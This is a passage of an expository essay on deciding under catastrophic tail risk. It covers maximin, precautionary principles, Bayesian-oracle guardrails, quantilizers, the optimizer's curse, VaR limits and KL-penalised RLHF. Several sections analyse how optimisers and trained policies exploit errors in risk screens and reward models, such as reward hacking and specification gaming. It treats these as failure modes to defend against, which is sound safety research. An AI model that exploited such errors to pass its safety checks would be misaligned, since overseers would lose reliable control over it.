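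William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions: the tail must be heavy enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would pay almost any amount to remove a minute chance of extinction, but real societies don't. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would require severe warming, severe damage and a failure to respond, and that governments can change course as they learn.

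In a toy calculation, today's consumption is 1 and the fall in its logarithm has a scale of 1, which is far more uncertainty than anyone has about the climate. The Student-t forecast has ten degrees of freedom, roughly what ten observations would give.

| Lowest possible consumption | Average worth of an extra unit, normal forecast | Student-t forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of today's | 7.4 | about 22 |
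| 0.01% of today's | 7.4 | about 380 |
| No lower limit | 7.4 | infinite |

Nordhaus is right that a floor removes the infinity. But Weitzman could point to the first two rows of the last column, where the answer changes by a factor of 17 depending on a floor that nobody can observe. In a 2011 reply, he argued that this sensitivity mattered more than the infinity itself. An analyst who assumes a normal forecast will never notice the problem, because the floor then makes no visible difference.

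A firm's owners can't lose more than its capital of 20,000, so that seems a natural limit on the loss. The firm's creditors, customers and neighbours bear any further loss. If the engine's designers cap the loss in their model at the firm's capital, they make the average finite by leaving out what those people lose.

### Choosing without probabilities

If probabilities are this unreliable, designers may prefer a rule that doesn't use them. Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares only the worst outcome of each option. Option A can lose at most 50,000 and option B can lose at most 100, so maximin selects B.

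The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that nobody could live by this rule. In his example, a New Yorker must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash, so under maximin the New Yorker should stay home. The rule's results also depend on which outcomes the designers list. If they list a faulty exchange that executes an order a thousand times, B's worst loss is no longer 100, and if every option can end in bankruptcy, maximin ranks them equally.

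Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, uses a range of probabilities. It computes each option's average under every distribution in the range and selects the option whose lowest average is highest. If the chance of A's large loss lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, A's lowest average is a loss of about 40, and the rule selects B. If the upper end of the range is instead 1 in 10,000, A's lowest average is a gain of 4.999, so the rule selects A and the firm goes bankrupt within weeks, as it would with a plain average. Doubt about the probabilities and the danger of repetition are different problems, and a rule that addresses one may not address the other.

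Taleb and colleagues reject any averaging when the possible harm is ruin. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Since ruin lasts forever, they count its harm as infinite, so any nonzero probability of it outweighs every finite gain. They require anyone proposing an action that might cause ruin to show, with near scientific certainty, that it is safe. They judge whether harm could be systemic by how it might spread, without estimating its probability. On this basis they would severely limit genetically modified crops, which they see as a public risk of global harm, but not nuclear power, whose harm they consider more limited and better understood.

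Counting ruin as infinitely bad creates the same difficulty as a Pareto index below 1. If two options both have some chance of ruin, both are infinitely bad, so we can't rank them. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That survival is strong evidence that such variations rarely do global damage, but Tegmark and Bostrom's correction applies here too, because nobody would be here to observe the record if the Earth had not survived.

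### When both choices could end in catastrophe

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong forms of the precautionary principle are paralysing because, applied consistently, they forbid every option. They require a government to avoid any step that might cause serious harm, but refusing to act might also cause serious harm. If a country bans nuclear power, it may burn more coal. If it delays a drug in case of side effects, patients may die of the disease. People who think the principle gives clear advice are usually considering the risks of only one option.

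Sunstein does accept a narrower rule. He thinks maximin may be reasonable when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, provided that regulators also consider the costs of precaution and the risks it creates.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner reaches a similar position from the opposite starting point in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He defends maximin when people lack reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. He counts only realistic outcomes, which excludes most far-fetched catastrophes. Taleb and colleagues think the objection applies only if both options threaten systemic ruin. If banning a crop causes local hunger and planting it could destroy ecosystems everywhere, their rule still forbids planting.

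Ord and colleagues give another reply when they consider whether their formula would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

These replies don't help when both dangers are real, as they are for the insulin pump. Suppose its designers estimate the risk of death from giving no insulin tonight at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, and from giving a moderate dose at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The highest estimate for the moderate dose is a hundredth of the lowest estimate for no dose, so the moderate dose is clearly safer, even though the estimates of its risk differ by a factor of 100. If the ranges overlapped, the designers would need better evidence or a rule such as choosing the option whose highest estimated risk is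 lowest.

### Bounding harm across several theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a way to compute such a highest estimate. They start with a list of theories about how the world works, each with a prior probability. As data come in, Bayes' rule updates these to posterior probabilities, raising them for theories that predicted the data well and lowering them for the others. A guardrail then blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a probability of harm.

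To decide what is plausible, they rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory stays on the list if its own probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 2% | 1 in 5 |

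With α at 5%, the cautious rule keeps theories 1 and 2, and the highest predicted risk is 0.1%. With α at 1%, it also keeps theory 3, and the highest predicted risk rises to 20%. Averaging all three theories, weighted by their probabilities, gives about 0.4%, which is higher than the 0.1% from the rule with α at 5%. A badly chosen α can therefore make the rule less cautious than averaging.

The paper proves a guarantee for cases where the true theory is on the original list and α is less than δ times that theory's prior probability. In those cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest figure never falls below the true risk, even if the situation producing the data changes. This requires a very small α. If the true theory had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the designers want 99% confidence, α has to be below 1 in 100,000, and any theory with even that little support can then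 block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, each of which has some of ten possible features. The agent can see each arm's features but doesn't know which of the ten raise the payout, which leaves 1,024 possible theories. The machine explodes if a payout is too high, so seeking higher payouts raises the risk. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. With α in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average over theories. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory was dangerous when it allowed a 10% chance of an explosion per action, because 25 actions at that limit carry a 93% chance of an explosion.

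The theory list can protect the record of harm from tampering. As long as recording works, the theories "harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" predict the same data, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. With a small enough α, both stay on the list. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block it even if it has never happened before.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) favours averaging over theories instead of using the most pessimistic one. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the average includes half the risk that explanation predicts. Averaging is less cautious about improbable theories, but under a strict limit both methods can reject the same action. If a theory with a probability of one in a million predicts certain ruin, the average risk is at least one in a million,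 far above a limit of one in ten billion.

In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) described a different form of the approach, for an AI that predicts but has no goals of its own. The guardrail divides the odds of harm if the system releases an answer by the odds if it withholds it, and blocks the answer if the natural logarithm of this ratio exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail allows an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, because the logarithm is about 0.7. It blocks an answer that raises the chance from 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 1 million, because the logarithm is about 6.9. This rule accounts for harm from inaction but does not limit the total risk.

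The 2026 paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards that. The proof assumes certain things about the training process and that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with. It also measures safety against the best prediction from the available data, not against the truth, and it leaves out mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which belong to Ord and colleagues' second term. A theory missing from the list of candidates has a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

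Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to make an agent wary of situations that its theories don't cover. They contrast their method, which uses a single very broad prior, with maxmin expected utility, which uses a set of priors. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. It learns from experience that familiar behaviour doesn't lead to −L, but it has no such evidence about anything new.

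Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent earns 0.9 per step. A new scheme should earn 1.0 per step but might lead to −1,000 per step from then on. The agent rejects the scheme if it thinks the chance of that loss is above about 1 in 10,000, since it would gain only 0.1 per step. If its expected reward ever falls to −1, which requires about a 1 in 500 chance of the loss, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

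The agent also hands control to its mentors at random steps to learn from them. The probability of doing so falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at nearly all steps. They also prove that the agent's own optimising policy is never the first to trigger an event that a short enough program could recognise. The proof uses an ideal form of Bayesian learning that no computer can carry out exactly. The guarantee does not cover a catastrophe that is too complicated for a short program to describe, or one that a mentor has already caused.

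## How optimisation finds the errors in a bound

An engine that rejects every option above a risk limit relies on estimates of risk, and some of those estimates will be too low. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the firm, and 1,000 options each have a true chance of 1 in 1,000. The engine should reject them all. But suppose its estimates are normally distributed on a log scale, centred on the true value with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. An option passes if its estimate is more than ten times too low, so about 159 pass. The optimiser then chooses among these options, each of which has ten times the permitted risk.

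Most real lists also contain safe options. If we add 1,000 options with a true risk of 1 in 100,000, about 841 of them pass, and 16% of all the options that pass are dangerous. The engine takes the passing option with the highest gain, and risky options often have higher gains. If gains average 10 for the safe options and 14 for the dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, the option it takes is dangerous more than 99% of the time. An auditor who checked a random sample of the options that passed would find 16% over the limit, although nearly every option the engine takes is over it.

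### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in estimates of value. In its simplest example, three alternatives are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 1,000 alternatives, the expected disappointment is 3.24.

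For risk, this means that an engine that picks the lowest of 1,000 estimates typically relies on one that is about 1,700 (10^3.24) times too low. A risk of 1 in 1,000 then looks like 1 in 1.7 million. This happens even when nobody wants a low estimate, unlike the error that arises when a company looks for reasons to release its model.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best option then often has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) replaces some faulty simulation results in the original paper but confirms this pattern.

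### How much stricter the screen has to be

One remedy is to screen options against a stricter limit than the real one. Options just over the real limit are the hardest to catch. The table shows how many times stricter the screening limit must be to keep the chance that any of them gets through to at most 5%.

| Options just over the limit | Errors of a factor of ten | Errors of a factor of two |
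|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 377 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 1,950 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 7,800 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 212,000 | 40 |

The margin grows slowly with the number of options but very quickly with the size of the errors. With 1,000 options and errors of a factor of ten, a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires a screen at 1 in 78 million. That screen would also block 97% of options with a true risk of one in a million, a hundredth of the limit. Multiplying every estimate by 100 isn't enough here, although it looked cautious for a single option. On average, 1.3 of the 1,000 dangerous options in the first example would still pass.

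Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a paper published a year after theirs that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Suppose true risks are centred on 1 in 1,000, and both the true risks and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The best guess for an option's risk is then halfway between its estimate and 1 in 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 3,200.

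Even that guess is too optimistic for a limit on probability, because a few options will be far riskier than their best guess and will dominate the average. To keep the average true risk at 1 in 10,000, the engine would have to set its threshold for estimated risk at about 1 in 1.4 million. This threshold is the same however many options the engine compares, but setting it requires knowing how risks are distributed. If high gains usually come with high risks, the engine has to assume a higher typical risk for options with high gains.

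### Larger losses in the worst cases

An optimiser can defeat a limit even when every probability is exact. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, studied an investor under a VaR limit, who must keep wealth above a floor with a stated probability. They found that when a large loss occurs, it is larger than it would have been without the limit.

In a small example, an investor has 100 and can buy contracts that each pay 1 in one kind of market. A contract for a good market (probability 90%) costs 0.835, one for a poor market (9%) costs 0.135, and one for a terrible market (1%) costs 0.03. Protection against a terrible market is expensive, at three times its expected payout. The investor maximises the average logarithm of wealth, and the floor is 90.

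| Rule | Wealth in a good market | In a poor market | In a terrible market |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 107.8 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Below 90 with a probability of at most 1% | 104.0 | 90 | 32.2 |
| Shortfalls below 90 worth at most 1 today | 103.2 | 90 | 56.7 |
| Never below 90 | 102.0 | 90 | 90 |

The VaR limit requires the investor to insure against a poor market but not against a terrible one. The investor pays for this insurance partly by setting aside less for a terrible market, so the limit makes the worst outcome slightly worse.

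The effect was also small in Basak and Shapiro's much fuller model, where the VaR investor's losses in the worst states were 1% to 10% larger than those of an investor with no limit. In many realistic cases, the VaR investor lost two to ten times as much in those states as an investor with a limit on expected losses, like the one in the third row. When the market had fallen and the outcome was still in doubt, the VaR investor also bought more shares than an investor with no limit, in the hope of getting back to the floor.

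*Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that the problem is milder if prices can jump, because the investor then moves closer to full insurance. But an investor who underestimates the jumps fails to meet the VaR limit.

The logarithm restrains the investor in these examples because it gives wealth near zero a very low score. An engine that maximises average wealth instead would sell as many terrible-market contracts as it could, because each one brings in 0.03 and costs 0.01 on average. A 99% VaR limit wouldn't stop it, because the loss has a probability of only 1%.

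A limit on expected losses or on CVaR would eventually stop the sales, because every additional unit of loss counts towards the limit. Both still allow a larger loss if it is rarer, whereas a hard floor or an exposure cap removes the incentive to make losses rarer but larger.

### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Another approach is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI summarises her work in *New paper: “Quantilizers”* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions people usually take in the same job. It ranks those actions by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability in the trusted distribution.

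The safety bound takes two steps. Let γ(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and c(a) its harm, which is zero or more. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution raises the probability of each surviving action by a factor of 1/q, so the quantilizer's probability P(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm = the sum of P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × the sum of γ(a) × c(a).

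With q at 1%, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If people doing the job cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose there are a million equally likely actions, and the only ruinous one has the highest score because of an error. A maximiser takes it every time, while the quantilizer takes it once in 10,000 decisions.

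A quantilizer works under a cap on each action's probability. It gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, so no other method with the same cap scores higher on average.

A factor of 100 still makes a strict limit hard to meet. To meet the earlier risk budget of one in ten billion per decision, the trusted distribution would have to cause ruin no more than once in a trillion decisions, and no human record is long enough to show that.

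### Ten decisions in a row

The bound also weakens when the engine decides repeatedly. If each decision causes harm independently of the others, expected harm over any number of decisions stays within 100 times the trusted level. But a risk of 1 in 10,000 per decision gives a 63% chance of harm over 10,000 decisions, as it did for option A, compared with 1% for the people the engine copies.

The bound is much weaker if harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose that one order in a hundred from human traders is unusually aggressive, that these orders score highest, and that ten of them in a row would crash the market. Traders who decide independently would place ten in a row once in 10²⁰ attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each order with q at 1% would place ten in a row every time. In general, quantilizing n decisions separately can multiply the probability of harm by up to (1/q)ⁿ.

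Designers can restore the factor of 100 by applying the method to whole plans, choosing at random from the best 1% of ten-order sequences. This leaves much less room for improvement at each step. If every order had to use the same fraction, the quantilizer could only choose each one from the best 63%. With 1,000 orders, the fraction would be 99.5%, which is barely different from copying people.

### Do quantilizers work in practice?

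*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, and an ordinary learning algorithm made it lean so far that it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the ordinary algorithms on all three tasks, but they did clearly better than simple imitation of people only on the hopping task, and somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. These quantilizers learned from a limited number of human examples and only approximated the ideal distribution, so the results are weak evidence about quantilization itself.

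Carey also shows that the guarantee doesn't extend to overall performance if actions can have unlimited benefits that the score leaves out. Suppose half of the trusted actions do hidden good worth 1,000 and the other half do hidden harm worth 1,000. The good and harm cancel out on average across the trusted distribution, but the quantilizer may keep only the harmful half. The bound on harm still holds, but it is useless because the trusted actions already do an average of 500 in harm, before counting any good.

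Finding a trusted distribution is also a problem. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests a model trained on human actions or writing, which the quantilizer could sample 100 times to find one action in the best 1%. The post is pessimistic about this approach because the model may imitate a person who only believes they are good, and because there is less reason to trust its outputs the more unusual they are.

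### When a small average change hides a large one

Developers of language models use a softer version of the same idea. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. From the reward they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, usually based on the KL divergence, one of the distances used earlier to build ambiguity sets.

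The penalty limits how strongly training can exploit an error, but the error's effect grows exponentially with its size. According to *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the penalty's weight. If β is 1, overestimating an output's reward by 7 makes that output about 1,100 times more likely relative to the others.

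*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, because some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty leads to arbitrarily useful policies.

For example, suppose the errors have a Pareto tail of index 2 and a minimum of 1. The reward is then overestimated by more than a million for one in 10¹² of the original model's answers. A new model that gives such answers once in 1,000, and is otherwise unchanged, has an average reward at least 1,000 higher, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02. If the errors were exponential with a mean of 1, such answers would be so much rarer that the same change would require a KL divergence of about 1,000.

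A quantilizer limits the largest ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. KL divergence averages the logarithms of these ratios over the new model's answers. The Rényi divergence of order 2 lies between them because it averages the ratios themselves and then takes the logarithm.

| Policy | KL divergence | Rényi divergence, order 2 | Largest increase in any probability |
|---|---|---|---|
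| Quantilizer with q at 1% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 100 times |
| One extreme answer in 1,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 | 1 billion times |

The second policy gives the extreme answers a billion times as often as the original model does, yet its KL divergence from the original model is much smaller than the quantilizer's.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Their result was therefore a warning about future sources of reward, not an explanation of what had gone wrong in 2024.

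In a direct response, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (April 2026) deliberately made rewards heavy-tailed in two different ways. Under the KL penalty, the measure of real quality rose at first, then began to fall as the training reward kept increasing. Higher-order Rényi penalties kept the two more closely aligned. The heavy tails were artificial, so the experiments support the theory but don't show how common the problem is.

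Other researchers have tried to correct the reward itself. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces an uncertain reward r with the pessimistic value

−β × ln E[e^(−r/β)].

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ − σ²/(2β). With β at 1, an answer with an estimated reward of 10 ± 4 scores 2 and ranks below one with 7 ± 1, which scores 6.5. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) similarly penalises answers whose internal features differ from familiar ones in directions where the reward model is uncertain. Both methods help when the reward model is uncertain where it is wrong, but they deduct almost nothing for errors where its estimated uncertainty is low.

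*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the policy can exploit mistakes in the reward if the penalty is weak, and that a strong penalty works well only if the trusted policy or the reward is already good. In tests on image generators, *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced exploitation of errors but performed worse than the paper's own method without one.

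### New data, separate estimators and weaker search

An option may pass a screen because of a lucky error, which a fresh estimate from separate data won't repeat. Each of the 159 dangerous options from the first example has only a 16% chance of passing a second, independent test. But if the engine can try another of them after each failure, there is an even chance that at least one of the first four passes. The designers should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and use the fallback action if they all fail.

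The next table compares four screens on 1,000 dangerous options, each with a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and 1,000 very safe options, each with a true risk of 1 in a million. Each individual estimate has an error of a factor of ten.

| Screen | Dangerous options that pass | Very safe options that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate below 1 in 10,000 | 159 | 977 |
| One estimate below 1 in 1.7 million | 0.6 | 411 |
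| Four independent estimates, each below 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 912 |
| Geometric mean of four independent estimates below 1 in 41,000 | 0.6 | 997 |

A safety margin alone removes the dangerous options but also most of the very safe ones. Using four estimates with a small margin removes just as many dangerous options and keeps nearly all the very safe ones, so it is usually better to spend money on better estimates than to use a large margin.

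This works only if the estimators are independent. If all four use the same simulator, they may share most of their error. Suppose the errors, in orders of magnitude, are 0.8 shared and 0.6 separate for each estimator. Each estimator's total error is then the same as before, but about 30 dangerous options pass the last screen instead of 0.6. Independence also disappears if developers train the engine against the second estimator, because the engine will then learn to exploit that estimator's errors too.

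Weaker optimisation does little to reduce the risk when the screen is bad. In the mixed list at the start, where 16% of the options that passed were dangerous, a random choice from the best ten would still be dangerous 98% of the time, and a random choice from the best 100 about 80% of the time. The quantilizer's bound does not rule this out, since 100 times 16% is more than 100%.

The two remedies work better together. If the designers apply the last screen in the table to that mixed list, about 780 safe options and an average of 0.6 dangerous ones pass. An engine that then takes the top-scoring option picks a dangerous one about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% if it chooses at random from the best tenth. Choosing at random also lowers the average gain per decision from about 16 to 13.5.
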